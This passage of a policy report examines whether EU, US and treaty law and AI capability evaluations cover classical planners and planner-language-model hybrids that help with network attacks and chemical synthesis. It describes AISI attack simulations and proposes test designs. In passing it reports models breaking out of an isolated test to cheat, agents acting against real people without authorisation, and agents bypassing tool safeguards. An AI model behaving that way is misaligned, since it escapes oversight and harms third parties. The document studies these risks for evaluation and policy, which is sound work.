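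Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that Silver's company will train in Google's data centres, so at least one of these companies is so far not taking the cheap, hidden route that Byrnes fears. A cloud provider can see a customer of that size, and a government can ask the company what it is building and how it tests it. Someone with a single graphics card and a better algorithm would be much harder to find.

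## What the laws on advanced AI cover

The main laws on advanced AI apply to models that took an enormous amount of computation to train, so in most places someone who trained a dangerous agent on a single graphics card would have no duty to report it. Lawmakers chose training compute as the measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it has roughly tracked what language models can do. Classical planners aren't trained at all, so these rules don't apply to them. That may not matter much if older laws on weapons, hacking and exports already cover the harm a planner could help someone do.

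The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers more kinds of AI than the American laws do. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and another for AI systems, a much wider group of products that need not contain such a model.

### The test for a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily check that, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, offers a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount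 of data takes about that much compute. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

One of the Commission's examples is a model built only to play chess or video games and trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times the compute threshold, but the model fails the test because it produces moves rather than language, images or video. The Commission confirms this result against the legal definition of a general-purpose model, which the model does not meet because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks. For the same reasons, MuZero would not be a general-purpose model, however much compute DeepMind had used to train it.

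A classical planner such as Fast Downward uses no training compute, so it falls below any training-compute threshold. A lawyer could argue about whether its plans are language, since it prints them as text and the Commission counts computer code as text, but the planner would still fall below the threshold.

| System | Over 10²³ FLOP? | Language, or images or video from text? | General-purpose model? |
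|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcriber, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Chess or video-game model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| Classical planner | No | Debatable | No |
| Small language model joined to a planner | Language model only | Yes | Language model only |

The speech transcriber passes the test but is not general-purpose, because the Commission excludes models that can do only a few things. The Commission also counts a model as general-purpose if it fails the test but is "exceptionally" general. A planner's developer might worry about this second exception, since the same program can route trucks, run elevators and plan an attack on a network. But it can do none of these until someone supplies a domain model, and it is doubtful whether a program with no trained parameters is an AI model at all.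 The Commission gives no example of a model that qualifies through this exception.

The exception would matter more for the kind of system Byrnes predicts. His estimate implies about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, a fortieth of the threshold. If the system were as general as he expects, it would count as a general-purpose model anyway. In practice, though, regulators would have to learn that the system existed without a large training run to draw their attention, and then show that it was general.

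In a hybrid, the rules apply to the language model and ignore the planner. Consider the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which researchers have paired with Fast Downward. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

which is over the threshold. Meta therefore has duties such as adopting a copyright policy and summarising the training data. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

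Those duties don't include looking for dangerous abilities, which the Act requires only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 times what Llama needed. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and one criterion is which tools the model has access to. The Commission could therefore take a planner into account, but it would first have to notice the combination, and anyone can connect a planner to a model after the model's release.

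### Whether a planner is an AI system

The Act's rules for AI systems have no compute threshold. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after release but does not have to. A planner runs on a machine, pursues an explicit goal and produces a plan that nobody specified in advance, so the only real doubt is whether it infers in the sense the Act requires.

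The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025, support both answers. They recognise two families of technique that allow a system to infer. One is machine learning, and the other works from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". The Commission lists search and optimisation among the methods in the second family. A planner searches a PDDL file, which is a representation of this kind.

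But the same guidelines list systems that may fall outside the definition because they infer only in a narrow way. One is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and judges the positions with a hand-written heuristic. A classical planner also searches ahead with a heuristic and does not learn from data. The Commission treats long-established use as a sign that an optimisation system does only basic data processing, which would be a reason to exclude planners, a technology more than fifty years old. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that the guidelines are unclear, and this seems right for planners at least.

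A planner is probably better read as an AI system. It takes a description of a task it has never seen and derives its own heuristic, whereas a chess program has the rules of one game built in. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also gives this reading some support. It did not change the definition, but it added a list of technologies that inspection bodies can apply to assess. One entry covers AI systems based on symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation. That entry would make little sense if no search program could be an AI system, although it does not prove that every one is. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

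Heuristics written by language models complicate this further. The European Commission says that programs that only speed up established optimisation methods fall outside the definition, even if they use learned heuristics or search strategies. The owner of a planner with a Python heuristic written by DeepSeek R1 could argue that the planner falls outside it too, because the heuristic only makes it faster.

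### High-risk uses

Classifying a planner as an AI system would change little, because the EU AI Act attaches no duties to most AI systems. Its demanding rules apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses as exhaustive. The list does not include planning an attack on a computer network or planning a chemical synthesis.

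The draft guidelines exclude network-attack planners from critical infrastructure, the high-risk area that looks like the closest fit. A system in this area is high-risk only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm. Programs that only improve efficiency or are used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify. An electricity company could therefore test its own network with an automated attack planner without making the planner high-risk.

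A planner that sends out ambulances, by contrast, would probably be high-risk, because dispatching emergency services is on the list. Its optimisation could be almost identical to that used to assign aircraft to air strikes. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to protect people who depend on a system working properly, which is the purpose of most of the high-risk list. It is less useful against someone who wants a planner to work properly for a harmful purpose.

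Classification depends on the use the provider intends, which the European Commission distinguishes from foreseeable misuse. Misuse becomes relevant only indirectly, when a company advertises its software for almost any purpose and does not clearly exclude the high-risk uses, because the draft then treats those uses as intended. A planner advertised for any scheduling problem could therefore become high-risk because a city might use it to dispatch ambulances. The company would then have to consider foreseeable misuse in its risk management. It could avoid the classification and this duty by clearly limiting the planner's uses in its manual, contracts and advertising.

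The draft deals with hybrids better than the rules for general-purpose models do. When several components work together towards a listed purpose, the European Commission assesses them as a single system, so a developer can't escape the rules by splitting the work between modules. The draft explicitly includes agents that coordinate their actions. A system like CheckMate would be assessed together with its planner, but only if its purpose were on the list.

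The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed the duties for the eight areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission can add high-risk uses without a new law, but only within the existing areas. Chemical synthesis would not fit easily into any of them.

The same amendment also contains a different kind of rule, which has no compute threshold and takes misuse into account. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has prohibited companies from marketing AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the company has not taken reasonable precautions.

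Lawmakers could write a similar rule for planners, but they would have trouble defining the prohibited output. A plan for breaking into a network is lawful when the network's owner asks for it, and a synthesis route for a toxic chemical may be part of legitimate research. Often no one can tell from the plan alone whether its intended use is legitimate.

### Military and open-source exclusions

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the July 2026 amendment did not change that. The current wording, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the exclusion to any type of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. The exclusion would cover a strike scheduler like Fire Factory or a war-planning system like Thunderforge, leaving them to military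 testing and weapons reviews.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sold the same scheduling software to an air force and an ambulance service, the civilian version would still have to comply.

The Act separately excludes systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. Fast Downward and AiZynthFinder are both open-source, so the Act would normally not cover them even if a court decided that they were AI systems. The Osborne Clarke text also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act therefore imposes almost no requirements on the planners that are easiest to get without leaving a record.

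### Thresholds in the United States

American laws set much higher compute thresholds and have no broad equivalent of the EU's high-risk list. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

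New York's RAISE Act, which was revised to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. It uses the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A planner doesn't meet the compute threshold in either state, and it wouldn't meet the condition about broad training data either. The small Llama model has less than a hundredth of the required compute, so the state laws would cover neither part of that hybrid.

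President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which was far too little to count as a frontier model but ten times the biological threshold.

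| Rule | Training compute | Other condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text | Applies |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | General-purpose model | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Foundation model | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Foundation model | Due January 2027 |
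| US order of 2023, any model | Over 10²⁶ | None | Revoked |
| US order of 2023, biological model | Over 10²³ | Mainly biological sequence data | Revoked |

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it remains a useful precedent. It treated a narrow model as dangerous because of its subject, whether or not the model could hold a conversation. A government could do the same for models trained on chemical reactions, though it would need a much lower compute threshold because the neural networks in synthesis planners are small. No compute threshold would cover a program like Synthia, which relies largely on rules that chemists wrote by hand.

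The current federal approach is harder to assess. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore cannot know whether officials are asking developers to test their models with planners attached. A stand-alone planner would presumably not count as a "top AI model" under any version of the framework.

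### Laws on conduct and purpose

Several older laws apply to a person's purpose whatever software they use, and some apply before anyone has been harmed. For planners, this partly supports the argument that the gap is harmless. On that argument, governments don't need to regulate a tool when they already punish what people do with it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, is the best example. It treats any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protective research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers a newly invented poison, including any that MegaSyn proposed, from the day someone makes it as a weapon, even if the poison appears on no list.

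The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop chemical weapons or help anyone else do so, and requires them to make the same conduct a crime for people under their jurisdiction. In the United States, attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so a person who used a synthesis planner to prepare a chemical attack could face prosecution there before making anything, if prosecutors could prove that this was the purpose. It is less clear when work on a computer becomes "development", a word the convention does not define.

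The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals, munitions and certain equipment, so the planner itself is not one. Inspectors visit factories and check declarations about chemicals, so they would not normally see what someone did with a planner on a laptop. The convention does not require the company that sold the program to find out who its customers are. The OPCW's experts have recommended such checks, but suppliers can ignore the recommendation.

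Computer-crime law covers some preparation as well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access and attempts at it. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, goes further by calling for bans on making or selling programs designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, if the maker or seller intends someone to use them that way. It explicitly protects authorised testing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers data as well as programs, so a domain model written to help criminals break into a particular bank could be prohibited.

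These laws would not cover a general-purpose planner, because nobody designed it mainly for crime. They would also not cover ordinary use of Core Impact's planner, since the company sells it for authorised tests. This seems the right result, because banning attack planners outright would take them away from defenders, who have been their main known users.

### Export controls

Export controls can require a licence even if nobody intends any harm, and they are one of the few areas of law that already regulate specialised software by what it does. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on military and dual-use goods, added to its control list software specially designed to generate, deliver or control "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a computer's defences. Members later exempted some work on disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. A commercial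 product that plans an attack and delivers the exploits could fall under this rule, but a planner that only writes a list of steps probably would not.

An even closer parallel is a 2021 United States rule that controls software for certain DNA-making machines if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The rule sets no compute threshold and applies whether or not the software is AI. A government could write a similar rule for synthesis planners by naming the function it wants to control.

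Other export rules depend on how the customer plans to use the product. In the EU and the United States, an exporter may need a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled product after learning that a customer intends it for chemical weapons. A software company that ignored a clear warning about a customer could therefore break the law without selling anything on a control list. But a company that asks its customers few questions is less likely to learn anything that would trigger the rule.

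Export controls have a large exception for public software. The United States generally leaves published software outside its rules, and Wassenaar's general software note exempts software in the public domain. Someone in another country can therefore normally download an open-source planner without a licence. Export controls also don't cover sales within a country, so they do little to stop a domestic attacker.

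Governments have more power over a hosted model than over one people have already downloaded. Lawfare reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. A government could put similar pressure on a company that hosts a synthesis planner, but an order to stop distributing an open-source planner would not remove the copies people already have.

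### What these laws reach before harm

The older laws let prosecutors act early, but usually only if they already know what someone is planning. A person who runs a free planner on a home computer to prepare an attack may be committing a crime from the start, but no law requires anyone to watch for this. Investigators would probably have to rely on an informant, a suspicious purchase or a mistake by the attacker. If the attack needs chemicals or equipment, controls on those give investigators a reasonable chance of detecting it, but a network attack may leave no sign until the intrusion begins.

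The AI laws require companies to examine a product and disclose risks before anyone has done anything wrong. No criminal statute requires this for a planner, so a developer with no harmful intent may be able to legally release a much better attack or synthesis planner without testing what it adds.

Lawmakers could extend that kind of duty to planners, but a definition wide enough to cover every dangerous planner would also cover software that schedules parcel deliveries and trains. A narrower rule for companies that sell synthesis-planning software would be easier to justify. It could require them to verify customers and investigate suspicious requests, much as chemical suppliers do, and lawmakers would not need to decide whether the software is AI. The rule would have little effect on people who use open-source planners at home.

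## What capability tests cover

No law requires developers to test planners for dangerous abilities. Companies and governments run many tests voluntarily, but nobody seems to have published one of a stand-alone planner. Testers have only occasionally given a language model planning software, and mostly leave the planning to the model.

### Models, tools and baselines

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.), the best-known international review of AI risk, excludes stand-alone planners by design. It limits its scope to general-purpose AI, defined as "AI models and systems capable of performing a wide variety of tasks" in different settings, and focuses on "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", a narrower remit than in the 2025 edition. Because the definition includes systems, it covers a language model joined to a planner, but not a planner alone. However, the report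 also gives figures on specialised biological tools, and it could cover synthesis planners in the same way.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar focus. In a report on models released up to October 2025, AISI wrote that it "primarily" evaluates "general-purpose Large Language Models". It often tests them as agents, with a scaffold that lets the model run commands and use tools. It has recently looked beyond general-purpose language models, publishing a study of safeguards in protein models in October 2026.

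The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also mostly published tests of language models, including a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities. In an earlier joint test in 2024, the American institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet bioinformatics software for some of the biology tasks. Future American tests may be harder to track. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

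Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. They also report test results for each major model in a system card or similar document. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes pre-release testing for dangerous biological abilities as standard practice for frontier language models, citing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. All three frameworks are about models, but the companies also commit to testing models with scaffolding or similar help, so that the results reflect what a user could achieve.

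Developers have included planning software in their tests at least twice. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an outside tester connected the model to several chemistry tools, including one that OpenAI's system card calls a synthesis planner. This tool suggested variants of a compound that a chemist could feasibly make, but didn't give a full route for making them. In a harmless example, GPT-4 combined the tools to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. In the other case, Anthropic helped to study Incalmo, the hybrid with a route-search program.

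Chemistry seems to get less attention than biology. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic wrote that it ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, it described tasks that required the model to use specialist biology programs, such as those that predict how a protein folds. A similar test with a modern synthesis planner would be easy to set up, since several planners are free.

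The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, has the most demanding written requirements. Companies are expected to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, including their tools and scaffolds. A company that took this literally would have to consider whether an attacker could attach a planner to the model. But the Code doesn't mention planners, so each company decides for itself whether to consider them.

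| Organisation or document | What it covers | Planner or synthesis software among the tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models, often with tools | Route search in Incalmo (2025) |
| OpenAI | Models, often with tools | Limited synthesis planner with GPT-4 (2023) |
| Google DeepMind | Models with scaffolding | Framework names none |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, with realistic tools | Names none |
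| AISI | Mostly language models, often with tools | None named for its network tests |
| CAISI | Mostly language models, some with tools | Bioinformatics software (2024), no planner named |

The choice of baseline also determines whether a planner's help counts as existing or added risk. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early Anthropic threshold that compared accuracy on questions about biological weapons with what people achieved "using Google alone". In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the baseline is instead what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. AiZynthFinder came out in 2020, so whatever a novice could already do with that planner is existing risk under OpenAI's definition. If a language model made the planner usable for someone who had never managed to run it, the improvement would count as added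 risk. Testers who used a search engine as the baseline could credit the model with help that a free planner already gave.

### A 32-step attack without a separate planner

AISI's simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", is the best public test of how far a language model gets when it does its own planning. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which takes 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI mentions no separate planner in its accounts of the test.

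In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step were equally likely to fail, an agent would need a success rate of about 96% per step to complete all 32 steps in 30% of attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). The models that lost track of long operations in 2025 were far less reliable than that.

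Results have since improved. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation involves industrial equipment, which the first version never reached because it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

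Irregular, an outside testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the company's network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were individual challenges, which are easier than a long chain. The model avoided detection in only about half of the evasion challenges and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A planner could not improve a score of 100%, so only harder tests could show whether it adds anything.

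These results weaken the argument that evaluators miss much by leaving planners out of their tests. In the Incalmo study, models from 2025 mostly failed without expert software. That study used different networks, so the results are not directly comparable, but newer models clearly need less help to organise a long attack.

"The Last Ones" may not be a good test of what a planner would add, though. AISI's experts arranged its weaknesses into a sequence, so an agent mainly has to find the next step and keep going. A planner helps most when there are many possible routes and most of them fail. The simulation also has no active defenders and doesn't penalize an agent for setting off alarms. In a defended network, each extra step could expose the attacker, so a shorter plan would be more useful.

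The scores also don't show why a model stops. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from such results whether a model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Giving the same model a planner would help separate these explanations. If it still stalled there, planning was probably not the problem.

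### Evidence that testers under-elicit

Critics of current tests argue that testers evaluate a model only with the software available at the time. After release, outsiders have months to attach better tools, and some know more about their field than the testers do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, acknowledges that results vary substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise.

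David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells automated security testing, so it has a reason to advertise this. Slater didn't say how much the training and the expertise each contributed, and he didn't mention a planner. His claim still suggests that a small company can get much more out of a model than a standard test does.

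AISI has found the same problem with computing budgets. It allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. In a separate study, AISI found that raising the limits changes agents' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. An attacker can pay for more computation, which takes less skill than building a hybrid.

Under-elicitation may be worst for open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Yet outsiders can modify these models most freely, with no provider watching. They are also cheaper at list prices. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, or spend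 the savings on expert software.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also favours broader tests. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a study of agents that use specialised biological software, warns that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that separate tests would miss, and recommends testing them in combination. The warning rests largely on conversations with experts, but the recommendation is notable because companies have publicly endorsed tests that would make their own work harder.

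Neither this evidence nor the Incalmo experiments isolate the effect of planners. The critics have shown that testers can badly underestimate a model's capabilities, but not that the lack of a planner is an important reason.

### Can an agent supply its own planner?

The opposing argument is that a modern agent can write code, so it can install a planner or build one. The planner Fast Downward is free and publicly documented, and the planning experiments showed that a language model can write a domain model and a heuristic. On this view, a test that gives an agent a command line and enough time already covers planners, and providing one in advance would only save the agent a few minutes.

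The Frontier Model Forum cites *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a June 2026 study by Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, as an indication that agents can already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. The Forum also expects agents to become better at recreating restricted tools from published papers, an ability AISI tested in a study published in October 2026. Recreating a classical planner should be easier than recreating a biological model, because the planner needs no training and its source code is available to copy.

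According to CSIS, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated cyber test in July 2026, gained internet access and obtained information that helped them cheat. Models capable of that could also download a planner.

An agent also has to recognise that a planner would help. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested mostly didn't even check the current state before acting. CheckMate beat a version of Claude Code that could search a large database of security tools, so access to tools was not enough. Both studies used models that are now old, and a newer agent might use the same tools better.

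Experts can also spend months or even years on a domain model, as Chematica's chemists did, whereas an agent in a test has to write one from the same token budget it needs for the attack. A good test therefore covers any planner the agent can set up quickly, but not a carefully built domain model that someone could give the agent after release.

The argument also depends on agents having internet access or a planner that testers have already installed. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI has tested models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In July 2026 its staff discovered that agents in a cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed the security of its tests. If testers respond to such incidents by cutting off internet access, agents can no longer download a planner, although they could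 still write a simple one. Testers who isolate their agents should therefore install the specialist software that an attacker could get.

Neither side can cite a published test that settles the matter. The necessary experiment is simple. Testers would run the same agent on the same network in three setups: with its usual tools, with a planner added, and with both a planner and an expert's domain model added. If adding the planner changes nothing, the agent either didn't need one or could already supply its own. If the agent improves only when it also has the domain model, testers should worry about expert knowledge that someone could add later.

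Ten attempts per condition would be too few. One version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and the other in six, but if they were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. A tester would need about 42 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. At $85 an attempt, three conditions would cost about $10,700 in model fees. That is cheap for an institute that already has the network, though an expert's domain model would add to the cost.

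### Biological tools as a comparison

Evaluators have already faced a similar problem with biological design tools, such as programs that design proteins or predict the properties of a virus. Like planners, these tools are specialised, often free and usually much cheaper to run than a frontier model. Universities develop most of them, and few universities have a team that tests for misuse.

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British research institute, published an index of the risks from AI-enabled biological tools. They found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as red, the level of highest concern, and 15 as amber, which calls for a closer look at each tool. More than 60% of the red tools are open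 source. Red tools make up 23% of the 57 assessed, but would probably be a smaller share of all 1,131.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the International AI Safety Report, repeats these findings and also reports that only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards. These tools are a different group from the 57 in the index. An earlier survey in Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* similarly found safeguards in fewer than 3% of biological models.

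The newer Epoch AI survey covers 1,196 models, of which 3.2% have documented safeguards. The rate is 95% for frontier language models and 1.4% for the rest. Only 2.3% of the 1,196 have a reported test for dangerous abilities, and 68% of those are frontier language models. This leaves about nine specialised models with a reported test, out of more than 1,100.

Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information for these counts from published papers, so it would miss a test that developers kept private. It also did not check whether the safeguards work, and a user can undo some of them in an open model by training it further. But such errors could not explain the large gap between 95% and 1.4%. Testing has concentrated on frontier language models even in biology, where specialists have warned about other tools for years.

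Most of the specialised tools probably don't need safeguards, since many have little potential for misuse. About half of the 57 advanced tools in the index required no immediate action. A low rate of testing therefore matters mainly for the few tools that could do serious harm, and an index helps to find them.

The comparison fits synthesis planners better than general-purpose ones. A program like Synthia already contains its chemistry, so a reviewer can rate its abilities on its own. Fast Downward contains no such knowledge, so a reviewer would have to rate it together with particular domain models. One of the eight categories in the index covers experimental design, simulation and automation, so the index's method already extends to software that helps plan laboratory work.

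Safeguards would also differ. Some developers of biological models remove dangerous data before training. AISI found this effective for protein models, though the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. The same approach could work for synthesis planners that learn from published reactions, but not for classical planners, which have no training data. Checks built into the planner may also fail. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable the safeguards in individual tools.

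### Adapting the biological method to planners

Pannu and colleagues proposed a procedure that would suit planners, though they did not assess any tools themselves. An evaluator first lists dangerous capabilities, then designs a test for each type of model, and decides in advance which results would be unacceptable and what the developer must do if they occur.

They recommend starting from capabilities because lists of particular pathogens soon become incomplete. Lists of chemicals do too. For a synthesis planner, a capability of concern might be giving a novice a route that works without an expert's corrections. For an attack planner, it might be finding a way through an unfamiliar network with incomplete information. Both definitions describe what the user can achieve, so they apply equally to a classical planner, a tree search and a hybrid.

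The second step matters because question-and-answer tests designed for language models don't work on other programs. Pannu and colleagues cite Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, whose biosecurity evaluation reused an existing scientific benchmark. Planning researchers could also reuse existing benchmarks, including the PDDL domains for network attacks and for making molecules. Pannu and colleagues also discuss "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure a dangerous ability through a harmless task. Evaluators could test a synthesis planner on harmless molecules that are about as hard to make as the dangerous ones, and chemists could then try its routes in a laboratory.

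A planner also needs someone to operate it, so its measured ability depends on the operator. Evaluators could handle this by testing people with neither kind of software, with each kind alone and with both. If s is the success rate under each condition, the extra effect of combining a planner (P) with a language model (L) is

(s_LP − s_L) − (s_P − s_0)

where s_0 is the success rate with neither. For the novice in the earlier invented example, this is (30 − 10) − (2 − 2) = 20 percentage points, the part that separate studies would miss. CSIS wants CAISI to coordinate tests that compare novices, experts, organisations and states with and without a model. A planner could be an additional condition in those tests.

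Deciding in advance which test results would be unacceptable is especially important for open-source software, because developers cannot recall it once they release it. If a planner produces such a result, the most useful response may be to withhold the domain model and release only the general search program.

Full tests would still be too expensive for most small developers. RAND is building a calculator that estimates a biological tool's risk from features its developer enters. A version for synthesis planners could take into account whether the program includes its own chemistry, how often chemists have made its routes work, and whether the supplier checks its customers. The results would help institutes choose the few planners to test fully.
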